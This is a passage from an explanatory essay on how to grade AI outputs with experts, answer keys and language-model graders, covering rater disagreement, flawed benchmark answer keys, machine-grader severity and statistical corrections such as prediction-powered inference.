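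The time saved by choosing also depends on the number of outputs. Three answers to a task require three scores or three choices, so choosing takes about 40% as long as scoring. Six answers require six scores but 15 choices if the grader compares every pair, and at the median speeds both methods take about 28 minutes. Evaluators with more than six answers per task can save time by comparing only some of the pairs. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that about ten comparisons per output are generally sufficient.

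### From an order to a pass mark

Comparative judgement shows which output is better but not whether either is good enough. In the Bradley–Terry example, adding 5 to the strengths of A, B and C leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. The same win rates could therefore occur whether all three models write memos that a partner would send or memos that would lose the client. Nagl objects to pairwise grading in exams partly because a candidate's rank depends on who else took the exam.

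Evaluators can recover an absolute level of quality from comparisons by including anchors, which are outputs of known standard. For each task, they could prepare a memo that only just deserves to pass and mix it in with the models' answers, without telling the expert which one it is. If she prefers model X's answer to the anchor on 14 of 20 tasks and model Y's on nine, their pass rates are 70% and 45%. A second anchor at a higher standard would show how many answers are excellent. The Remote Labor Index already uses a form of this method, with the professional's work as the anchor.

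Someone still has to decide which memo barely passes, so the anchor depends on how strict that person is. But they decide only once per task, and other experts can inspect the decision. The evaluator can also reuse the anchors next year, which makes it easier to compare new models with old ones. Picking the better answer doesn't explain what was wrong with the other, so the expert could add a short reason for each important criterion. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested anchors and reasons together on legal answers.

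### One expert's blind spots

A better question can't supply knowledge that the expert lacks. Suppose the patent attorney has missed a recent court decision that changes the test for obviousness. If she writes the rubric, it will award points for the old test. If she compares two memos, she may prefer one that applies the old test confidently over one that applies the new test correctly. Her verdicts could be perfectly consistent over hundreds of tasks. Adding tasks is often a better use of money than adding graders, but here it would only repeat the mistake.

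Experience doesn't guarantee protection either. In *JudgmentBench*, attorneys with at least 20 years' experience matched the intended order in 56% of their choices, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The answer can therefore depend on which qualified expert an evaluator hires. The senior attorneys weren't necessarily worse judges, since there were only seven of them and they may have been less impressed by length.

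Most research on comparative judgement also relies on groups. The median dataset that Kinnear and colleagues analysed had 22 judges, and they quote earlier advice to use at least ten. One study with nine novices had a reliability of 0.76 by the usual Bradley–Terry statistic, which compares the spread of the scores with their margins of error. But when the researchers repeatedly split the judges into two random groups, the typical correlation between the groups' scores was 0.26. A single expert can't be split into groups, so her choices could produce a similarly high statistic, and there would be no way to check from them whether colleagues would rank the outputs differently.

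An evaluator who can't afford a second grader may still be able to pay a colleague for an hour before grading starts. The colleague could list what a good answer needs without seeing the expert's rubric, then compare the list with the rubric. Any important item that appears on only one of them is worth discussing, since changing the rubric before grading takes far less work than changing it after the expert has graded 200 answers.

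## The case that expert disagreement is information

Two attorneys who compare their lists of what a good memo needs may find a difference that neither will give up. One passes any memo with sound legal analysis. The other also requires the memo to tell the client what to do next, because many clients act on a memo without calling back. Suppose they grade the same answers from two models:

| | Model X passes | Model Y passes |
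|---|---|---|
| First attorney | 80% | 70% |
| Second attorney | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 45% | 55% |

The first attorney thinks X is 10 points better, and the second thinks Y is 30 points better. The average puts Y ahead by 10 points, which neither attorney believes. If only the first attorney had graded, the study would have reported a win for X, and readers wouldn't have known that an equally competent colleague would have favored Y.

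Perspectivism is the view that evaluators should keep and report disagreements between experts. Perspectivists accept that graders make mistakes, but they think evaluators too often assume that a disagreement must be a mistake.

### The perspectivist argument

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) call their version of this argument crowd truth and base it on experiments with medical sentences. They asked crowd workers which relation, such as cause or treatment, a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They disagreed about a sentence that said people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. A careful reader can infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't say so. The spread of answers showed that the sentence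 was ambiguous, which one person's answer could not have shown.

The medical experts agreed with each other on only 30% of the sentences, so using experts didn't remove the disagreement. They also sometimes marked a relation because they knew it to be true, even when the sentence didn't express it. Aroyo and Welty found that more detailed guidelines reduce disagreement without improving quality, because they force people into choices they may not believe in.

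*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to fields that people usually consider objective. It cites a study of ovarian cancer slides in which kappa was only 0.25. It also distinguishes two versions of perspectivism. In the weak version, researchers collect several opinions on each item and combine them into one label. In the strong version, they keep all the opinions and use them to train and test a model. Only the strong version would preserve the two attorneys' separate results.

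### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to expert grading of AI outputs. They wrote messages from fictional users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of the messages.

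Three certified psychiatrists graded all 360 responses on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model had written them. They had first attended one 90-minute calibration session, where they reviewed the scales, discussed what each level meant, graded practice examples and talked through their differences.

| Factor | Reliability of one grader (ICC) | Alpha | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
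|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
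| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These figures are very low, and even the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings had a reliability of at most 0.556 on any factor. The largest gap was on boundaries (whether the chatbot makes its limits clear and recommends professional help), where psychiatrist A's mean was 1.69 points above C's.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about the most dangerous subjects, suicide and self-harm. It is safer to add psychosis, because the grades varied slightly more for responses that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide. On average, the three grades for a response about suicide lay 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. That difference is statistically significant, though its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26.

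The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly generous if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response could drive people away. C stressed that users differ in culture and circumstances that the chatbot can't see. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, whereas A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be giving therapy.

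Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that further calibration or adjudication wouldn't resolve the disagreement. B said in the interview, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers argue that more discussion might make the grades match, but only by pressing someone to abandon a defensible position.

### The case for error

Evaluators who see disagreement as error can accept all these figures and still dispute the conclusion. On boundaries, most of the disagreement comes from some psychiatrists consistently grading higher than others, and an evaluator can subtract that gap like any other difference in severity. The three grades for a response lay about 0.77 points from their mean. The distance would have been 0.69 if each psychiatrist had given every response their own average grade. For active listening, the actual distance was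 0.43 and the same calculation gives 0.14, so much more of the disagreement there was about individual responses.

The negative alpha is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one grader gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. Alpha is then about −1, although the graders don't disagree about which responses are better. Psychiatrist C graded almost this uniformly, giving 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues point out that C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that A gave a 4, but this is close to C's overall rate of 92%, so C's grade hardly depended on A's.

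The rubric may have caused part of the gap. Level 2 for boundaries begins with "No disclaimer", while level 4 requires a clear role statement and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI partly fits both levels. The criterion is double-barrelled, and C's reading is arguably the more literal one. Separate yes/no questions about the reminder and the referral would probably have produced near-perfect agreement. The psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether the reminder matters, but the evaluator would have known that this was the point in dispute.

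Jafari and colleagues also misread their own scale in one place. They take C's high grades on the harm factors to mean that C saw more danger than the other psychiatrists did, and treat this as part of a coherent strict outlook. But a 5 on their rubric means no foreseeable harm. If C used the scale as written, C was the strictest psychiatrist on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which could still be a coherent position but isn't the one they describe.

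Finally, with only three psychiatrists, we can't tell whether a grade reflects a psychiatrist's outlook or something else about that person. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so C's low grades could come from a concern for cultural context or from another trait of C's. A and B both listed their theoretical orientation as biopsychosocial, yet B's average grade was 0.43 points lower than A's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need several psychiatrists with each outlook, and would have to identify those outlooks before the grading.

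### Tests that separate the two readings

Evaluators can check which reading fits their own graders:

| Test | If the disagreement is error | If the graders have different standards |
|---|---|---|
| Each grader regrades some outputs blind | Graders often change their own grades | Graders repeat their own grades and still differ from each other |
| The evaluator subtracts each grader's mean | Little disagreement remains if the error was severity | Graders may still rank the outputs differently |
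| Graders discuss their differences and regrade | Someone accepts that they missed something | Each understands the other's reason and keeps the same grade |
| Graders give reasons | The reasons don't match the grades | The stated standard predicts the grades |

No single test is decisive. For instance, subtracting an expert's mean score to correct for strictness can also remove a real standard. If C marks down every response without an AI reminder, and almost none has one, C's scores look like those of a generally strict grader. Subtracting C's mean would then amount to deciding that the reminder doesn't matter.

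### Twenty-eight graders and a hidden duplicate

Each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently each would grade the same response. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of consistency in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, though mostly with novices. They paid 28 computer science students at King's College London, 21 of whom had never graded before, to mark Java assignments with the course's rubric. Groups of four marked the same 40 assignments in two batches, two weeks apart. The second batch repeated one assignment from the first.

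Six graders noticed the duplicate. Of the 22 who didn't, only one gave it the same four grades both times. Yet 24 of the 28 said in interviews that they had graded consistently. The scale had 14 steps, from F to A++:

| Skill | Alpha between graders (average of the groups) | Average change in a grader's own grade |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 1.79 steps |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | 1.25 steps |
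| Readability | 0.05 | 1.36 steps |
| Documentation | 0.05 | 1.57 steps |

When a grader marks the same program twice, a few weeks apart, and the marks differ by nearly two steps, the grader is making errors, whatever their philosophy. Some of the disagreement between these graders must therefore be noise, and it would be a mistake to keep all of it as a record of their perspectives.

Graders in the study may also have had different standards. They repeated their own marks more consistently on elegance and readability than on correctness, but agreed with each other less on those two skills. Settled personal tastes in code would produce this pattern, and Messer and colleagues explain it that way. The evidence is thin, because each person regraded only one assignment. The low alphas may also be partly due to most assignments getting high marks. Measured by Gwet's AC2, agreement was about the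 same for all four skills, at 0.59 to 0.64.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Like AI outputs that need expert grading, research papers are complex work that only specialists can judge. In 2014, the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they differed on 203 of 882 papers in 2021, or 23.0%.

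Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them, so the 2021 figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Each decision usually involved at least three reviewers who could discuss the paper, so a single reviewer would probably have been even less reliable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar problem at 46 conferences, where independent reviewers were consistent on only 61% of comparisons between two papers.

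Differences in reviewers' leniency were a minor problem at NeurIPS in 2014, although they dominated the psychiatrists' grades for boundaries. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) splits each NeurIPS score into the submission's shared quality, the reviewer's general leniency and a remainder, with variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Subtracting each reviewer's mean to remove the differences in leniency would raise the share of variance that reflects shared quality only from 46% to 50%.

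Cortes and Lawrence call the remainder subjective opinion, but the scores can't establish that. No reviewer scored the same paper twice, so a considered dislike of the topic and a bad mood on the day would look the same. They also suggest that reviewers may weight rigour, originality and clarity differently. Their remedy is for reviewers to score each of these separately and for the committee to set the weights, which would solve the problem of the two attorneys who weighted analysis and writing differently.

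The 2021 organisers went further with a mild version of the discussion test. After the decisions, they showed the committees' senior members the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought:

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper was borderline, with no real disagreement | 48% |
| I still stand by our committee's decision | 45% |
| The other committee was right | 7% |

The borderline cases are mostly noise around a pass mark, and the 7% are admitted mistakes. The remaining 45% could reflect different standards, but Beygelzimer and colleagues note that people also find it hard to change an opinion they have already formed. The organisers received feedback on only 99 of the 203 papers, and the two committees never discussed the papers together. Some written comments described plain errors, such as one committee missing an incorrect proof that the other had spotted.

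Discussion is also an imperfect test because it can create agreement without improving the decision. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but the two committees reached opposite verdicts. When graders change their minds after talking, the evaluator should ask why. An answer like "I hadn't seen that the statute was repealed" is evidence that the first grade was an error, but "I didn't want to hold things up" is not. Discussion seems most useful when the answer can be checked, as in the project Thomas and colleagues describe, where experts judged factual consistency.

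### Asking for reasons

Graders' reasons can distinguish disagreements that look alike in the grades. In one of Messer and colleagues' groups, an assignment received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+. The program opened three windows, one of which did nothing. The two stricter graders marked it down for the useless window, while the others gave more weight to the optional features the students had added. Both positions are defensible, and the rubric had no rule for choosing between them.

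Another assignment in the same group received two Fs, an A and an A+. Both graders who gave an F said the program wouldn't compile. The researchers had accidentally added extra files while anonymizing the assignments, and had told all the graders to delete them and regrade, which these two probably hadn't done. The evaluator should discard the Fs rather than average the four grades or preserve them as different perspectives.

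People can invent a reason after the fact, so a stated standard is more convincing if it predicts grades. C's standard is easy to test by searching the 360 responses for explicit reminders that the chatbot is an AI, then checking whether C gave those responses high marks for boundaries and the rest low ones. Other researchers can do this because Jafari and colleagues have released the ratings.

Perspectivists have their own test for bad graders. Aroyo and Welty treat a worker as low quality if he or she consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker. This distinguishes a minority with a shared standard from someone clicking at random, but it requires many workers. In their experiments, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 workers per sentence. With three psychiatrists, one who alone held an unusual but reasonable standard would look much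 like a careless grader, and with one psychiatrist the test is impossible.

Basile and colleagues list the cost of extra graders as a drawback of their approach, especially in fields like medicine, and say that separating subjectivity from error is an open problem.

### One corrected score or several

If disagreement is mostly error, the evaluator should correct mistakes, adjust for graders' severity where a linking set allows it, and average the grades into one score with a margin of error. More graders make this score more accurate.

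If competent graders have different standards, adding graders only makes the average more precise, and the average may still describe nobody's judgement. The average also depends on who is on the panel. Adding another psychiatrist who shares C's view would lower the chatbots' scores for boundaries even if the chatbots stayed the same. The evaluator should therefore report a separate result for each standard. If one model leads under every standard, readers can conclude that it is better without deciding which standard is right. If the ranking depends on the standard, as it did with the two attorneys, readers need to choose the standard that fits their use.

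Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start grading. This is a good idea, but a label such as "safety-first" is too vague for readers to know what a passing grade means. A standard such as "passes only if it reminds the user that it is an AI" is much better, because another person can apply it and check the grades. Requiring standards this specific also stops careless graders from defending every odd grade as a difference in perspective.

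Most projects will need to resolve some disagreements and report others. If one attorney passes a memo that cites a repealed statute and the other fails it for that reason, the evaluator should correct the passing grade. If they disagree about whether a memo must tell the client what to do next, the evaluator should publish both pass rates.

A lone expert can do some of this too. Thomas and colleagues describe a project that labelled possibly toxic messages by several standards, including a strict one that counted any offensive word and a relaxed one that allowed for context. The first attorney could similarly record two verdicts on each memo, one for sound analysis and one for sound analysis with clear next steps. Doing so takes little extra time once she has read the memo, and would show readers that X leads on one standard and Y on the other. She can only include standards she knows about,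 though, which is another reason to get a colleague's list before she starts.

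## The case for answer keys and machine graders

All the remedies so far require an expert to read the answers. An attorney who spends twenty minutes grading each of 50 answers needs about 17 hours for every new model, and her severity, drift and personal tastes affect every grade. The fourth view is that evaluators should use most of the expert's time before any model has answered. An expert can write an answer key once, and a program can then grade any number of models against it in seconds, always by the same standard. Where no key is possible, a language model can grade the outputs, and the expert only has to check a sample.

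### Turning research problems into numbers

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for work that normally needs a specialist to judge. It tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each contributor had to supply an answer that was easy to verify but hard to guess.

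Some of the answers were already numbers. Others were formulas, which are harder to grade because physicists can write the same expression in many equivalent ways and with different symbols. The researchers thought that using a language model to compare the formulas would add another source of error, so they asked the agents to put in specific values instead. One problem was to find the rate at which axions (hypothetical particles) turn into photons inside a solid. The researchers added values for the refractive index, the axion's speed and other quantities, and asked for the rate at two masses.

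With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. In the first round of grading, Astra appeared to have missed several more. When Chandra and colleagues checked with the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones. An automated analysis later found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so more than one number was defensible. The researchers widened the key to accept answers based on the conventions the agents had chosen.

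An answer key records one expert's earlier judgement, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a grade. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong lists three kinds of faulty question: those that are ambiguous, those with a wrong key, and those with a grading fault, such as a program that rejects "4.00" when the key has "4". *TheoPhysEval* had both ambiguous questions and wrong keys.

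A key is much easier to correct than a set of grades, though. Once a physicist fixes a solution in the key, a program can regrade all five agents immediately, whereas an attorney who discovers she has been applying the wrong test for obviousness has to reread every memo.

Agreement with a numerical key is also stronger evidence than agreement between two pass/fail verdicts, which often match by chance. If a physicist and an AI agent separately arrive at the same long decimal, both almost certainly calculated it correctly, unless they used the same faulty formula from the literature. Astra's 49 matches are therefore good evidence that those answers in the key are right.

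The main drawback is that the program checks only the final number. First Proof's referees read whole proofs and could reject one that relied on a fact nobody had proved. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. Similarly, the patent attorney could write an answer key for the date of an earlier patent, but not for whether an argument about obviousness is sound.

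### Wrong answers in the key

As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of their apparent failures. Suppose 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, and models never give the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right on 60% of the questions has 43% of its answers marked wrong, and only 7% of those are actually right. A model that is right on 98% of the questions has 6.9% marked wrong, and 71% of those are actually right.

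This has happened with MMLU, a long-established multiple-choice test of academic subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes an audit by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them.

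One of these questions was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 34 of the 63 wrong keys. It had also corrected 51 keys that the models didn't unanimously disagree with, so unanimous disagreement identified only 40% of the 85 known errors. If it also identified 40% of the errors in the questions that MMLU-Redux hadn't covered, the 29 found there imply a total of about 70 in those questions. That would bring the overall total to roughly 155, or 3% of all the questions.

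Errors can be far more common in some subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, the earlier review by Gema, Leang and colleagues, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. The faults it describes range from copying mistakes, where the source's B became a C in the key, to questions that lacked necessary context. A model's overall MMLU score could therefore be roughly right even if its virology score meant very little.

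Questions that every model fails are a good place to look for errors in an answer key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a set of questions about images, with ten people's answers to each question. It counted an official answer as disputed if no more than three of the ten people had given it. By this measure, 13% of all official answers were disputed, compared with 53% for questions that every model failed.

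Evaluators can't just replace the key with whatever answers the models agree on. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight machine-generated answers all agreed on more than half the questions in each of three medical tests. Judged by the tests' keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Some of these mismatches may be errors in the keys, but that can hardly explain most of the 79%. An expert can use the models' unanimous answers to choose which answers in the key to recheck, but she still has to decide which answer is right.

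That decision can be difficult too. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The organisers' own review, which also covered health questions, gave a lower figure, with experts disagreeing with about 18% of the answers. The organisers also announced a version of the exam that they would keep revising.

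Rechecking also has to be fair to every model. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. The researchers reviewed the answers marked wrong for a few models and one person, and found some words that fitted all three clues but weren't in the key. Reviewing only these answers was unfair to the other models, but the 18,866 different wrong answers were too many to check by hand. The researchers therefore reviewed every remaining one that had appeared at least six times and rescored all the models.

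### A language model as the second grader

Many tasks have no answer key, but a language model can grade them. The best argument for using one is that experts often disagree with each other too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested AI models on spreadsheets, presentations, legal documents and other work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled AI work with a professional's, taking over an hour per comparison. OpenAI, which made the test, also trained a model to make these comparisons. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the model agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

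The gap sounds small, but it is larger when measured in mistakes. Suppose every comparison has one right answer, all experts are equally accurate, and graders make their mistakes independently. If each expert is right with probability a, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the machine is right with probability m, the same reasoning gives its agreement with an expert:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71, so a = 0.82

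a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m) = 0.66, so m = 0.75

On these assumptions, the machine makes about 25 mistakes in 100 comparisons and an expert makes about 18. Over 220 tasks, this would matter little if the mistakes were random, but they would distort the ranking if most of them favoured the same model. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish between these cases. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and don't consider the machine a full substitute.

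OpenAI's grader also judges OpenAI's models, so it may favour them. The evidence on whether machine graders favour their makers' models is mixed. Katoch and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's models. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) checked three machine graders and found no meaningful effect, although grades for its short answers depend less on the grader's taste than grades for a presentation do.

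Older findings of bias may no longer apply. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which Owen Queen and James Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. Within 15 months of publication, most no longer held or had become much weaker. Evaluators worried about favouritism should therefore test the grader they plan to use.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, used four sets of expert-graded answers to compare five ways of instructing a machine grader. Giving the model a single rubric worked best, reducing its average error by 9 to 25 percentage points. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into separate criteria or optimising the prompt with software, did worse. In several cases the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders,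 for less than a thousandth of the cost. This supports RAND's advice to use machines in place of non-experts, but it doesn't show that machines can replace experts.

Splitting the criteria can still be useful when evaluators want to publish a score for each one. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, asking for each score separately roughly halved halo effects. It remains unclear whether machines show stronger halo effects than trained people, because two comparisons in the same study gave opposite results.

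### Severity and version changes

*LLM Judges as Raters* mainly tested whether machine graders have the same faults as human ones. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56, so the models looked about equally good by that measure. But the most lenient model scored the essays 30 points higher than the human graders on average, and the strictest scored them 189 points lower. On a set of English essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the scale, while the two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

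Grading each essay several times didn't solve this. It made each model's scores more stable, but the average was still too high or too low. Comparing some of the scores with human ones helped more. The study measured how far each model differed from the human graders on a few essays, and then subtracted that difference from its other scores:

| Human-graded essays used for the correction | Typical error on other essays (points) |
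|---|---|
| 0 | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten human-graded essays provided most of the benefit. The remaining error comes mainly from disagreements about individual essays, which subtracting an average can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Correcting it with 100 human-graded essays reduced that to 10%, but the model now wrongly passed another 16%. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and were imperfect, so some of these apparent errors may not be the model's.

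Machine graders don't get tired, but their standards can change when the provider releases a new version. All five version changes in the study shifted the scores. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the same essays 133 points lower. A school that switched versions between two years could have mistaken this for a steep decline in its students' writing. Having each new version regrade the same 20 essays would usually have revealed four of the five shifts. Detecting the smallest, 19 points, would have required about 100 essays.

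A difference in severity between two machine graders may not cancel out when they compare AI systems, either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two models grade three AI research assistants on 931 yes/no criteria:

| Research assistant | Score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Score from Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69% | 81% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62% | 77% |
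| Grok3 DeepSearch | 58% | 62% |

Gemini and Claude ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini scored OpenAI's system 15 points higher than Claude did and Grok's only 4 points higher. OpenAI's lead over Grok was therefore about 4 points with Claude as the grader and 15 with Gemini. These scores show no sign that Gemini favoured its maker, as it gave Google's system a smaller lead over OpenAI's than Claude did.

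### Mistakes that machines share

Evaluators can cheaply have several models grade each output and take a majority vote, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' misunderstandings in 100 items from maths tutoring conversations. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the agreed human labels. An evaluator who saw only the agreement between models would have thought their labels were much more accurate than they were.

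Machine graders share some mistakes on cases that people find clear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined errors by several kinds of machine grader. In a sample of 12 errors on medical answers, the physicians had been unanimous about 11. Adding more machine graders of the same kind won't help with such cases.

### The alternative annotator test

Evaluators need some way to decide whether a machine is good enough to replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the machine with each human grader in turn:

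1. At least three people and the machine all grade the same 50 to 100 outputs.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each output, the evaluator measures how well the machine's grade matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's grade matches them.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the machine does at least as well as the absent person, and how often the absent person does at least as well as the machine. Ties count for both.
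4. A statistical test shows whether the machine's figure is higher than the person's figure minus a margin, called ε (epsilon).
5. The evaluator repeats this for each person, with an adjustment for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three attorneys and a machine grade 100 memos, and we compare the machine with attorney A by how closely each matches the other two attorneys. The machine matches them better on 12 memos, A matches them better on 18, and they tie on 70. The machine does at least as well as A on 82% of the memos, and A does at least as well as the machine on 88%. The machine is therefore 6 percentage points behind, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

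If ε is 20 points, the machine is 14 points inside the margin, or about two and a half standard errors, so it wins against A. If ε is 10 points, the machine is only 4 points inside, which could easily be luck, so it doesn't win. The result depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values with four models, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 30 points, and nearly all failed when it was below 5.

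They recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, so a machine can fall further behind an expert than behind a crowd worker and still pass. They reason that replacing an expert saves more money and effort. That may be a sensible trade, but passing then means that the machine was good enough given the savings, and readers could easily take it to mean that the machine was as good as the experts.

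Lopsided grades cause another problem, much as they do for percent agreement. In one set of summaries, 89% received the top score as their most common human grade. A machine that gave every summary the top score would tie nearly every time and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer grades more weight.

The test works with two human graders, but its developers advise against using so few. When A is set aside, the machine can be compared only with B, so the test shows whether the machine resembles B but not whether it matches a wider consensus. Another version, for a single expert, treats her grades as correct and checks whether the machine or some non-experts come closer to them. The patent attorney could use this version to decide whether a machine or a few law students should grade the rest of her memos.

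*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a later version that doesn't need the same people to grade every output. It still needs at least three human grades per output, but about 100 outputs are often enough. The test repeatedly replaces one human grade on each output with the machine's and checks how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, disagreement can rise by at most a tenth. If the human graders have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall no lower than 0.56.

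They tried this with 18 models on 20 datasets, and the machine passed in 35% of cases. Choosing the best of five prompting methods for each model raised this to 47%, though trying five methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human graders' alpha is at least 0.2. The three psychiatrists who graded chatbot responses had an alpha below 0.2 on seven of their eight factors, so the test could hardly have validated a machine against them.

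### Correcting a machine with an expert

A machine grader that isn't good enough to replace an expert can still make her grades more useful. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that a small set of human grades is unbiased but imprecise, while a large set of machine grades is precise but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two, using the human grades to measure and remove the machine's bias.

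Suppose a machine grades 900 outputs and passes 62% of them. The evaluator also has 100 other outputs, chosen at random from the same 1,000, and both the machine and an expert grade these. The machine passes 60 of them and the expert passes 51. On this sample, the machine's pass rate is 9 points too high by the expert's standard, so the evaluator takes 9 points off the machine's result:

estimate = 62% + (51% − 60%) = 53%

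The margin of error depends on how often the two graders disagree. Suppose they disagree on 17 of the 100 outputs, with 13 that only the machine passes and four that only the expert passes. The uncertainty has one part from the machine's 900 grades and another from the correction:

variance = 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 900 + (0.17 − 0.09²) ÷ 100 = 0.00026 + 0.00162 = 0.00188

margin = 1.96 × √0.00188 = 8.5 percentage points

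The expert's 100 grades alone would give an estimate of 51%, with a margin of 9.8 points. To narrow the margin to 8.5 points without the machine, she would have to grade about 33 more outputs, which would take 11 hours at twenty minutes each. The saving is useful but modest. Most of the uncertainty comes from the correction, so even a million machine grades would leave a margin of 7.9 points.

A machine grader that is always lenient in the same way is more useful than an erratic one. If the machine had passed the 51 outputs that the expert passed and nine others, the two would have disagreed on nine outputs, and the margin would be 6.4 points. With the same two pass rates but 35 disagreements, the margin would be 11.9 points, and the evaluator would have done better to ignore the machine.

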